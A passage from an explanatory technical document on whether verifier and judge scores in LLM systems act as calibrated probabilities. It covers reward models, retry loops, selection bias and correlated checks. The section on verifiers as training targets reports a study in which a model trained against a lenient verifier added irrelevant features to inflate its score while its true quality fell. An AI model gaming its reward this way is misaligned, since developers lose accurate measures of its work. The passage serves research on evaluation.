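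Temperature scaling raised the ECE of the models' vote share from 2% to about 12%, although it lowered the ECE of the Dawid-Skene probabilities from 9% to 2%. The vote share likely got worse because the models were sometimes unanimously wrong, which left the right answer with a vote share of zero. Temperature scaling minimizes the log score, which penalizes such cases so heavily that a few of them can make the fitted temperature flatten every other probability. Adding a fraction of a vote to each option before fitting would avoid the zeros.

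## Whether a verifier's score is a probability

A vote compares a model's answers only with each other, while a verifier scores an answer or part of one, often between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 may not mean an 80% chance that the answer is right, because the score may refer to a different event, or it may refer to the right event but be too high.

### What each kind of score refers to

Some verifiers score finished answers. If developers train one on answers marked right or wrong, its score can estimate the probability that an answer is right. But many reward models, which developers use to train language models, learn from pairs of answers in which a person preferred one to the other. The usual formula is

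Pr(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where r is an answer's score and σ is the logistic curve used in Platt scaling. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so a single score has no meaning as a probability. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, put single scores from the open reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 through the curve anyway. The result was 0.90 where only 47% of the answers were right. The difference between two scores is easier to calibrate, and *WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE of 2.8% for it after Platt scaling. But that probability is about which answer is better, and both may be wrong.

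Process reward models score partial solutions. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that researchers use the name both for models that estimate whether a step is correct and for models that estimate whether the solution will end in a right answer. If a weak model writes a correct first line for a very hard problem, the probability that the line is correct is close to one, but the probability that the solution will end in a right answer is close to zero. The second probability also depends on which model will write the rest.

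With a language model used as a judge, the prompt names the event, such as "the final answer is correct".

### Ranking, thresholds and budgets

Calibration makes no difference when a system only ranks candidates. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In beam search, the system extends several partial solutions by one step at a time and keeps the best few. Park and colleagues note that both depend only on the order of the scores. Squaring scores of 0.9 and 0.5 gives 0.81 and 0.25, and the same answer wins. (Picking the winner does affect how far its score can be trusted, which is a separate problem.)

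The scale of a verifier's score matters when a system compares the score with a fixed threshold. If the system accepts every answer that scores above 0.8 and sends the rest to a person, inflated scores will cause it to accept answers that someone should have checked. The scale also matters when a system uses the score to decide how many answers to sample.

### Measuring a partial solution's chance of success

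Park and colleagues tested process reward models as estimates of eventual success. They define p as the probability that a particular language model will reach the right answer if it continues from a particular partial solution. Nobody can observe p directly, so they estimated it by repetition:

1. The language model writes eight solutions to a question.
2. The researchers cut each solution after every step.
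3. From each cut, the model writes eight new completions.
4. The share of these completions with a right answer is the estimate of p, which the researchers compare with the reward model's score for the same partial solution.

Eight completions give a rough estimate of p. If p is 0.1, all eight will fail 43% of the time, making the estimate zero. These errors largely cancel in an average over many partial solutions, so they can't explain a reward model whose scores are consistently too high.

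The scores from the main reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, were consistently too high. For partial solutions by six open language models with up to 8 billion parameters, their ECE was between 0.10 and 0.28 on MATH500 and between 0.24 and 0.51 on the harder AIME problems. For R1-Qwen-7B, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the mean squared error on AIME was 0.414, of which 0.402 came from overestimates.

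### Why the scores are too high

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, offer an explanation. Developers often create the training labels by having a strong model complete the partial solutions, and then use the reward model with a weaker one. The error splits into two parts:

score − p_weak = (score − p_strong) + (p_strong − p_weak).

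The first part is the reward model's own error. The second is the difference in ability between the two language models, and it remains even if the first is zero. If the strong model would finish a solution correctly 90% of the time and the weak one 40% of the time, a score that is exactly right for the strong model is 50 percentage points too high for the weak one.

Qiao and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with images. When the same model had produced the training labels and the test labels, the errors varied but centered on zero. When a weaker model with 2 billion parameters wrote the completions, the scores were too high on average, and more so on unfamiliar problems. Their remedy is to train several reward models and average their scores, giving more weight to models that predict well and to those that give lower scores. However, a weighted average can't fall below the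 lowest score, and even that may be too high if all the reward models learned from the same strong model.

Confusing the two events probably adds to the problem. A verifier that looks for errors will give a high score before the model has written anything, however hard the question is, because there is no wrong step to find.

### Why temperature scaling falls short

Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning (which replaces each score with the success rate of its bin) all compute a new number from the score alone. Suppose a reward model gives 0.8 to two partial solutions, one to an easy problem with a 0.9 probability of success and one to a hard problem with a 0.1 probability. Each method will give both solutions the same new number, which will be badly wrong for at least one of them.

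Park and colleagues found that these methods helped when nearly all the scores were too high, as with Llama-3.2-1B, the weakest of the six models. The methods typically failed on AIME after being fitted to the easier MATH problems. Temperature scaling can't move a score from above 0.5 to below it. None of the six models solved more than about 14% of the AIME problems on a single attempt, so a score that started above 0.5 would usually remain far too high.

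### Quantile regression

Park and colleagues instead retrained the reward model, which can use the question and the steps so far to tell easy cases from hard ones. They replaced its output layer with one that predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of p. A correct 10% quantile is a cautious estimate, because the true chance of success falls below it in only 10% of cases.

For a quantile β, a prediction r and a measured success rate p, the training loss is

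β × (p − r) if the prediction is too low, and (1 − β) × (r − p) if it is too high.

With β = 0.1, a prediction that is 0.2 too high gives a loss of 0.18, and one that is 0.2 too low gives a loss of 0.02. Training therefore lowers the reward model's prediction until about nine in ten success rates lie above it. With β = 0.5, both errors give the same loss, and the best prediction is the median success rate. The training data came from 500 MATH questions, and training changed only a small share of the reward model's weights.

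The table gives the ECE of the original score and of the new median:

| Language model | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | AIME before | AIME after | AIME success on one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 | 8.9% |
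| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 | 7.8% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 | 14.1% |

The improvement on AIME is large, but forecasting zero for every partial solution would also give a low ECE there. That ECE would equal the average success rate, which should be close to the last column. Only the result for R1-Qwen-7B is clearly better than a constant zero. Retraining removed the overestimation on AIME, but these figures don't show that the new scores distinguish solutions that will succeed from those that will fail. On MATH500, the gains for the two Qwen2.5 models were small, and when every bin has equal weight, the error for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.098 to 0.123.

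Because the reward model learns each quantile separately, its 90% quantile can end up below its 50% quantile, which is impossible for true quantiles. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) prevents this with a method based on optimal transport, which learns a single curve that never decreases from low quantiles to high ones. On average, the method reduced ECE by 70% on MATH500 and 52% on AIME, compared with 47% and 25% for quantile regression. But the paper's version of quantile regression trained only one new layer and left the rest of the reward model unchanged. On AIME, optimal transport still had an ECE between 0.30 and 0.42 for five of the six models, while Park and colleagues got below 0.10 for all six. The scores before calibration also had larger errors in the later study, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, but they give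 no reason to prefer optimal transport to full retraining.

### What an inflated score does to a sample budget

If each sample is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of N samples is right is 1 − (1 − p)^N. To make this at least C, a system needs

N = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

samples, rounded up. Suppose the target is a 99% chance of at least one right answer. If the verifier's score is 0.5, the formula gives 7 samples. But if the true success rate is 0.1, the system needs 44, and with 7 it has only a 52% chance of getting a right answer at all. The verifier must then also pick that answer out.

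Park and colleagues used this formula with a target of 99% and a maximum of 64 samples. With the original scores, the system drew only about one sample per MATH500 question. The formula sets the number of samples to one only when the score is at least 0.99, so the reward model must have rated nearly every question that highly before the language model had written anything. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy was 23%, the same as with a single attempt, compared with 48% for all 64 samples. With the retrained model's 10% quantile, the system drew about 41 samples and reached 46%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it drew 15 samples and reached 84%, compared with 85% for 64. In every case, the system still used the original scores to choose the final answer, since ranking didn't require the retrained ones. On AIME, the system drew 58 to 64 samples per question with the retrained model, so it saved very little.

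Even a calibrated score can lead to too small a sampling budget. Suppose a verifier gives a score of 0.5 to a group of questions, half with a success rate of 0.9 and half with 0.1. The score is calibrated, and a success rate of 0.5 would need 7 samples for a 99% chance of a right answer. But 7 samples give a right answer for only 76% of these questions, because the hard half has only a 52% chance. Reaching 99% on average takes 38 samples. This is why Park and colleagues use a low quantile, and why Ma and colleagues average the chance of success over the whole predicted range of p. With a 99% target and a 10% quantile, the proven guarantee is still at most 89% (0.99 × 0.9), even if the verifier always picks out a right answer and the budget is unlimited, because the true rate may be lower than the quantile in one case out of ten.

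### Overconfidence in language model judges

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one subtly wrong. The judges chose an answer and stated their confidence:

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 0.12 |
| o3-mini | 74% | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 |
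| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 27% | 0.57 |
| Mistral Nemo | 20% | 0.74 |

More accurate judges were generally better calibrated. Some judges scored below the 50% that guessing should give, possibly because the scoring counted a judge as wrong if its verdict changed when the two answers swapped places, or if it declared a tie. If so, the results would exaggerate the judges' overconfidence, because their stated confidence referred to a single verdict but the scoring used a stricter test. Other ways of measuring confidence did no better for GPT-4o, with an ECE of 0.47 for agreement among ten verdicts and 0.45 for token probabilities.

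Small judges can do poorly even on easier material. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked eight models with up to 7 billion parameters for the probability that an answer was correct, on eight tasks with 40 answers each. Afrin and Shihab say the judges could also see the reference answer. The average ECE was 0.39 and the average Brier score was 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always reporting 50%. Four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters averaged 0.30, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.23. Correcting a small judge's scores with Platt scaling fitted on a different task made the Brier score worse in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling with only 16 labels from the task itself made it worse in 9%.

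Training a judge to output probabilities seems to improve its calibration, but part of the gain can come from higher accuracy. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 26.7% for an ordinary Qwen2.5-32B judge and 5.2% for its best trained one, while accuracy rose from 69.6% to 90.9%. A judge that always reported 96% confidence would have almost the same ECE at each of those accuracies, so the whole improvement could be due to more correct verdicts.

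Agnihotri and Kapoor, whose company built the judge they tested, provide the most detailed recent evidence. The judge is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with an extra output layer for choosing among options. They recalibrated it once with Platt scaling on 1,024 labelled mathematics answers, then had it grade 25,600 answers from a small model in training. Its ECE was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for token probabilities from the original Qwen model. Both judges were underconfident overall, but the new judge was overconfident on a subset of problems that the small model usually failed. It gave those answers an average probability of 0.28, and 17% of them were right. This is the hard-easy effect again, so a judge calibrated on a mixed set of questions may be overconfident on the hard ones, where a system most needs verification.

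How closely the score matches accuracy also depends on the subject. Before recalibration, answers that the judge scored above 0.9 were right 94% of the time on general-knowledge questions but only 74% of the time on programming tasks. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that a judge that reads code without running it can't predict every hidden-test failure. Running the code would provide information that recalibration can't.

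The same study also supports the distinction between the two events for process reward models. The researchers tested whether Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had been so overconfident about eventual success, could predict whether individual steps were correct. A simple map fitted to 100 labelled solutions was enough to recalibrate its scores for this event, giving an ECE of 0.012. Its AUROC was 0.954.

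### Rewards for training a verifier

Developers can also reward a verifier for good confidence reports during training. Whether this produces honest probabilities depends on the formula.

Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, trained a verifier to rate two solutions at a time from 0 to 10. They convert each rating v to

p̂ = 0.1 + 0.08v

and give a reward of ln p̂ if the solution is right and ln(1 − p̂) if it is wrong. This is the log score with its sign reversed, restricted to values between 0.1 and 0.9 so that the penalty can't become infinite. If the true chance is in that range, the best rating makes p̂ equal to it. For a solution with a 70% chance of being right, the best rating is therefore 7.5, not 7. Any chance of 90% or more calls for a 10. A user who divides the rating by ten will get probabilities that are too extreme, even from a verifier that has learned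 the reward perfectly. As evidence of calibration, Garg and colleagues show that training moved the ratings of right and wrong solutions further apart. That is evidence of discrimination.

Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *SEVA*, trained a verifier that decides whether a source supports a claim and reports a confidence γ between 0 and 1. Part of its reward is +0.15γ if the verdict is right and −0.10γ if it is wrong. If the verdict is right with probability q, the expected reward is

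0.15qγ − 0.10(1 − q)γ = γ(0.25q − 0.10).

This increases with γ when q is above 0.4 and decreases with γ when q is below 0.4, so the best report is always 1 or 0. When only two verdicts are possible, the more likely one has at least a 50% chance of being correct, so a verifier that chooses it should always report full confidence.

The table shows the expected reward for a verdict with a 70% chance of being right. The last column uses the Brier score with its sign reversed.

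| Reported confidence | SEVA's linear reward | Log reward | Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.038 | −0.69 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.053 | −0.61 | −0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.068 | −0.76 | −0.25 |

Yuan and colleagues justify the unequal weights by arguing that a confident mistake does more harm than a confident correct answer does good. But their weights make the bonus larger than the penalty. Swapping the two would raise the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, but the best report would still be 0 or 1.

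The trained verifier sometimes reported less than full confidence, as in two published outputs that give 0.85 and 0.92. The confidence term is a small part of a total reward of up to 1.28, and training lasted only about 350 steps, so the verifier may not have had time to learn the best strategy. Longer training could make its confidence less informative. Yuan and colleagues evaluated the verifier's accuracy and the structure of its output, but neither measure would reveal this loss of information. Replacing the linear term with a Brier reward would remove the incentive to exaggerate confidence, and the Brier reward would need no clamping because its penalty cannot exceed 1.

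## Reliability after a verifier filters or selects answers

Many composed systems use a verifier only to decide which answers to return. A user who sees an answer labelled "verified" needs to know how often such answers are right. That depends as much on the generator as on the verifier, and also on how many attempts the system made before an answer passed.

### The reliability of an accepted answer

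Suppose a generator is right with probability p, and a verifier accepts a share t of its right answers and a share f of its wrong ones. Of all answers, tp are right and accepted, and f(1 − p) are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

A verifier might accept 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. On a task where the generator is right 60% of the time, the verifier accepts 54 right and 8 wrong answers out of 100, so 87% of accepted answers are right. On a task where the generator is right only 20% of the time, the verifier accepts 18 right and 16 wrong answers, so 53% of accepted answers are right. A developer who measured 87% on the first task and reported that confidence for every verified answer would be overconfident by 34 points on the second, even though the verifier still accepts the same percentages of right and wrong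 answers.

When a verifier accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by t/f, where t is the share of right answers the verifier accepts and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If t is 90% and f is 20%, the factor is 4.5. If 20% of a generator's answers are right, raising that to 95% among accepted answers takes a factor of 76, so a verifier with the same t could accept at most about 1.2% of the wrong answers.

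The rates at which a verifier accepts right and wrong answers change with the task and the generator. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models check each other's answers on 12 benchmarks. The models accepted right answers more often on easy problems, and they missed more errors when a stronger model had made them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that unit tests also miss more errors from a stronger model. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. A developer who switches to a better generator therefore has to measure the verifier's acceptance rates again.

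Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, report that weaker models have more "false positives" on HumanEval, meaning that a larger share of their accepted programs are wrong. This can be true even if a smaller share of the weaker models' wrong programs pass the tests. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong.

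### Stated confidence after a check

Filtering can improve the calibration of an overconfident generator, because it raises accuracy while the stated confidence stays the same. A generator that always states 90% and is right 60% of the time is overconfident by 30 points. After the verifier above filters its answers, the gap is 3 points. On the task with 20% accuracy, the gap falls from 70 points to 37.

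This improvement can disappear if the check also raises the reported confidence. In *Beyond Component Strength*, Krishnan (2025) added a second verifier model to a system that answers questions from documents, and average confidence rose from 0.829 to 0.988. Krishnan treats this average as an indicator of calibration, but doesn't compare confidence with accuracy at each confidence level. The test had only 50 queries, and one design labelled refusals "abstained" while the other labelled the same refusals "unsupported". The experiment doesn't show that the answers became more reliable to match the rise in confidence.

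### Retrying until an answer passes

When the verifier rejects an answer, many systems generate another. This affects the reliability of accepted answers over a mixture of questions, but not on any single question, because attempts at the same question all have the same chance of being right and the verifier treats them all the same way.

Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the generator is right 90% of the time on the easy ones and 10% of the time on the hard ones. With the same verifier, accepted answers are 98% right on easy questions and 33% right on hard ones. A single attempt passes on 83% of the easy questions but only 27% of the hard ones, so most accepted answers are to easy questions. With more attempts, the hard questions eventually get accepted answers too.

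| Maximum attempts | Questions with an accepted answer | Accepted answers that are right | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 82% | 45% |
| 2 | 72% | 77% | 55% |
| 3 | 80% | 73% | 59% |
| 5 | 90% | 69% | 62% |
| 10 | 98% | 66% | 65% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 65% | 65% |

Retrying raises the share of questions answered correctly but makes accepted answers less reliable. A developer who tracks only that share will see steady progress, while a fixed confidence of 82% overstates the reliability of accepted answers more and more. The number of attempts helps predict whether an accepted answer is right. An answer that passes on the first attempt is right 82% of the time, compared with 60% on the second, 43% on the third and 36% on the fourth.

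The first row also shows that a verifier can reduce the number of correct answers. With a single attempt, the system answers 50% of the questions correctly without a verifier and 45% with one, because the verifier rejects some right answers and nothing replaces them. In Iyengar's data on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, a filter of this kind lowered the share of solved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1% when the agent had one attempt.

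Whether a retry is worthwhile depends on the harm from a wrong answer. If a right answer is worth 1 and an accepted wrong one loses 4, the average value per question in the example is 0.05 with one attempt and −0.12 when two are allowed. Stroebl and colleagues calculated the best limit on attempts for four Llama models on HumanEval, using 200 samples per task. At the same ratio of harm to benefit, the limit was never more than five, even if computing was free. The share of accepted programs that were wrong grew with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks within a few tries and the remaining tasks were more likely to yield a wrong program that passed.

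Real benchmarks can be split between easy and hard questions almost as sharply as the example. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reports that, over repeated attempts at GPQA, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct solved 36.8% of the questions less than 10% of the time and 20.9% more than 90% of the time. With the example verifier, and assuming the model's success rate on each question is the midpoint of its reported range, about 78% of accepted answers would be right after one attempt and 61% with unlimited attempts.

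Iyengar's results can be used to check this reasoning against real judges. On MATH-500, eight language model judges accepted 93% of Llama's right answers and 51% of its wrong ones. Llama was right 78% of the time, so the acceptance formula gives an accepted answer an 87% chance of being right. But when Llama wrote 4 to 64 solutions per problem and the system returned one that a judge had accepted, the returned answer was right only about 81% of the time. Applying the formula separately to each difficulty band and averaging the results also gives 81%. Differences in difficulty could therefore explain the whole shortfall, although this calculation assumes that the judges are equally accurate on every problem.

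The effect is larger for a weak generator. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) drew 32 answers to each GSM8K question from a model with about one billion parameters and selected one with a verifier that was wrong at random:

| Verdicts that were wrong | Selected answers that were right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% |
| 10% | 53.1% |
| 30% | 28.7% |
| 50% | 21.1% |

The last row is no better than picking an answer at random. For the second row, the formula would give 71% at an accuracy of 21%. But on 23% of the questions, none of the 32 answers was right, and a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers will almost always accept at least one of them. A verifier that checked only the answer's format did no better than chance, at 21.3%.

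Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, overlook this effect of mixed difficulty in one of their definitions. They define a verifier's benefit as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the generator's accuracy, and describe this as the improvement from unlimited retries. In the example with easy and hard questions, their measure gives 32 points, but unlimited retries gain only 15. The measure still predicted well which pairs of models would benefit most. Over 144 pairs, its correlation with the measured improvement became considerably stronger as the limit on attempts rose from three to ten. It is therefore more useful for choosing a verifier than for reporting confidence in an answer.

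### Picking the highest score

A system can also score several candidates and return the one with the highest score, instead of accepting the first answer that passes. Suppose an agent writes ten plans, each with a 60% chance of success, and a verifier estimates each plan's chance with random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 75%, but the chosen plan still has a 60% chance of success.

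Smith and Winkler described this problem in decision analysis in *The optimizer's curse* (2006). Even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate will, on average, be worth less than estimated. In a correction of some simulation results (2007), they confirmed that this gap shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate.

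Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for normally distributed scores. The winner's score is too high on average by

√(V(1 − λ)) × m_N,

where V is the variance of the errors and λ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. The last factor, m_N, is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution: 0.85 for three draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. In the example, the plans don't differ, so λ is zero and the error is 15 points. If the plans' true chances varied as much as the errors do, λ would be 0.5 and the error 11 points.

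The remedy is to move each score towards the average before comparing it with a threshold. With λ = 0.5, a score of 82% becomes 71%, halfway to the average of 60%. A hierarchical Bayesian model makes this kind of correction, and *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a blog post on the same problem, notes that Smith and Winkler used such a model in their analysis.

An unbiased score is correct on average among plans with the same true chance, while a calibrated score is correct on average among plans with the same score and so already includes the adjustment. If the candidates are independent of each other, a calibrated score stays calibrated after selection, because the losing candidates' scores carry no information about whether the winner is right.

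Candidate answers to the same question are usually not independent. On the mixture of easy and hard questions, a developer could calibrate the verifier's verdicts by reporting 82% confidence for an accepted answer and 11% for a rejected one. If a system then chose one accepted answer from ten answers to ten different questions, the 82% score would still be accurate. If all ten candidates answered the same question, the chosen answer would still have a score of 82% but would be right only 66% of the time, the same rate as with ten attempts.

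The verdicts on the losing candidates are now useful because they indicate how hard the question is. If the verifier accepts eight of the ten candidates, the question is almost certainly easy, and the winner is about 98% likely to be right. If it accepts only one, the question is almost certainly hard, and the winner's chance of being right is 33%. A system that keeps all the verdicts can report a much more accurate confidence than one that keeps only the winner's score. Alternatively, the verifier could account for the question's difficulty when it scores each candidate.

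Iyengar proves that as the number of candidate answers grows, the accuracy of the highest-scoring one approaches the accuracy of answers at the top of the score range. A verifier that is good on average can still do badly here if it gives its highest scores to wrong answers. In the same data, choosing answers by the combined score of many verifiers gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500. On GPQA it gave about 43%, no better than Llama's average attempt and worse than using a single judge to accept or reject answers (46% to 49%).

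### Choosing the best version of a system

Developers face the same bias when they compare versions of a whole system. Li and Long tested 25 ways of running GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K, picked the one with the fewest errors on a labelled set and calculated a 95% upper limit for its error rate. The error rate on the remaining questions exceeded that limit in 22.5% of random splits of the data, when it should have done so in roughly 5%.

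A proposed wider limit on the error rate accounts for the number of versions tried. It is valid no matter how many versions the developer tries or when testing stops, but it is loose. For a choice among four versions, the limit was 10.9% when the actual error rate was 3.9%. A developer with enough labels could instead test the chosen version on new questions.

A rule that accepts only changes with a measured improvement adds another bias. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out a case where the change is harmful. Suppose a change lowers a system's success rate by 2 points and the measurement has a standard error of 2 points. The change will look like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured gain averages about 1 point, which is 3 points too high. A system that accepts many such changes could get steadily worse even though each one was measured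 as a gain.

### Checks that make the same mistakes

Adding a second verifier helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. For the generator with 60% accuracy, a second, independent verifier with the same acceptance rates would raise the reliability of accepted answers from 87% to 97%. A second verifier that always gives the same verdict as the first would leave it at 87%.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models the cases in between. In its model, a system returns an answer only if every check accepts it, and some wrong answers are more convincing than others. In the table, the generator is right half the time, and each check accepts 30% of wrong answers on average. In the last two columns, the verdicts of two checks on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. In the last column, the checks also accept only 67% of right answers on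 average.

| Checks | Independent, all right answers pass | Correlated, all right answers pass | Correlated, some right answers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 75.1% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 98.2% | 75.1% |

Testing a single check can't show whether later checks would be correlated with it, because its result is the same either way. Each further check improves reliability less, because the wrong answers that survived earlier checks are the most convincing. If a tenth of the wrong answers pass every check, no number of checks can raise this generator's reliability above 91%. In the last column, reliability starts to fall after five checks and reaches 62% after 20. Some wrong answers pass nearly every time but few right ones do, so a long series of checks removes right answers faster than the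 remaining wrong ones. These results come from theory and simulated data, but developers can estimate the correlation for a real verifier by running it twice on each of a set of wrong answers.

In Iyengar's experiments, the value of extra checks depended on the task. On MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Replacing one verdict with the majority of nine raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, and overall success hardly changed. On GPQA, the same step cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on how many solutions Llama wrote. A majority vote makes accepted answers more reliable only if it lowers the acceptance rate for wrong answers relative to the rate for right ones.

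The size of such gains is hard to predict from average rates. Iyengar's model used the judges' average acceptance rates to predict gains of 3.7 to 10 points on GPQA, which was about double the actual gains or more. When the model instead used the judges' verdicts on each question in a labelled sample, it predicted gains of 1.2 to 4.6 points, which was almost exactly right. The average rates did not reflect that the judges accepted both right and wrong answers more readily on some questions than on others.

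A model that checks its own answers is especially likely to miss their errors. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six models on questions about medical images and found that the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers on average. To find out whether the models were lenient with all wrong answers, the researchers had each one judge wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than those of the others, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high after adjusting for how lenient the verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were.

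At those ratios, a verifier that accepts half of another model's wrong answers would accept 70% to 89% of its own. Suppose 60% of answers are correct before verification and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones. Then 73% of accepted answers would be correct when it checks another model, but only 60% to 66% when it checks itself. The lower figure is no improvement on the accuracy without verification.

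Asking the model to solve the problem again without seeing the first answer didn't help much, because it made the same or a compatible error in 79% of cases. After five rounds of using the verdicts as feedback, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the data set, were still wrong and accepted. Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower test. The model first identifies a visual detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative. A fresh call then looks for that detail without seeing either answer, and its observation decides the verdict. This reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 points compared with the best method that hid the proposed answer.

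A simpler remedy is to use a different model as the verifier. In tests of 37 models on nine benchmarks, Lu and colleagues found that verification helped least when a model checked itself and most when the verifier came from another model family. The more similar the two models' solutions were, the smaller the gain. Stronger models were better at checking other families but no better at improving their own answers. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even across developers, so a verifier from another company may become less independent as models improve. Running the code or looking up the source avoids much of this problem.

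### Routers that pass on hard cases

A router sends each question to one of several models. In a common design, called a cascade, a small model answers when it is confident and passes the remaining questions to a larger one. If the small model's confidence is calibrated, it stays calibrated on the answers the router keeps, because the router selects them by that confidence. The larger model's confidence may not stay calibrated on the questions it receives, because the router selects them by the small model's confidence.

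Suppose a larger model is right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones. On an equal mix it is right 70% of the time, so a constant confidence of 70% is calibrated. Then suppose a router lets a small model keep 45 of 50 easy questions and 10 of 50 hard ones. The larger model receives the remaining five easy questions and 40 hard ones and is right on 54% of them, so a confidence of 70% is 16 points too high. Lowering the router's threshold, so that the small model keeps more questions, would change the mix again. The ten hard questions the small model kept never reach the larger model, so improving the larger model can't correct errors on them.

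Passing on only the hard cases can also weaken discrimination. Arbuzov points out that each stage of a cascade narrows the range of cases the next one sees, so more of the variation in that next stage's scores comes from noise. Tests of the larger model's calibration and discrimination would therefore have to use questions the router passes on.

### Verifiers as training targets

Training a generator with a verifier's score as the reward is selection on a much larger scale, because the training searches for outputs that score well. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a setting where software could calculate the true score exactly. A four-billion-parameter model explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. The true score was higher when the explanation named the features of the request that determined the decision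 and no others.

One verifier only checked whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so adding irrelevant features didn't lower the score. After 150 training steps, it gave the model's explanations an average score of 0.940, while their true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In one typical explanation, the model listed eight features when three were enough. Training with the exact score raised the true score to 0.871 on average. A second verifier that didn't penalize irrelevant features led to the same behavior, with a reported score of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692.

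These scores measure the quality of an explanation, not the probability that it is right, but a calibrated probability would have the same problem. It would be calibrated on outputs the generator produced before training, and training then favors the outputs that the verifier overrates. However, training with a language model as the judge did no harm in this setting, and random errors mainly slowed learning. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the training with other models and settings, training with the first verifier again lowered the true score in all ten runs, but the loss varied in size and clearly exceeded the noise in only seven.

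## Recalibrating the whole system

A developer can recalibrate each component separately or fit one map on final outcomes. Recalibrating the components of the document system takes three maps, which give the chance that the retriever found the current rules, that the reader copied the limit correctly, and that the checker's verdict is right. Recalibrating the whole system takes one map, from the confidence shown beside an answer to the share of answers at that confidence that were right.

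### Labels and guarantees

With 500 test questions, the three component maps require 1,500 labels, because someone has to judge each stage's output on every question. The end-to-end map requires 500, which are often easier to get because a user or a hidden test can mark a final answer without knowing how the system produced it.

Calibrating the components also guarantees little about the final answer, because the stages' failures may or may not coincide. A map fitted on final outcomes avoids this problem because the outcomes already reflect any retries, repairs and dependence between stages. Suppose the reader gives every answer 95% confidence, and 380 of the 500 labelled answers are right. The map replaces 95% with 76% (95% confidence interval 72% to 80%), whichever stage caused the errors. It estimates the probability that the final answer is right, which is how the user will read the number.

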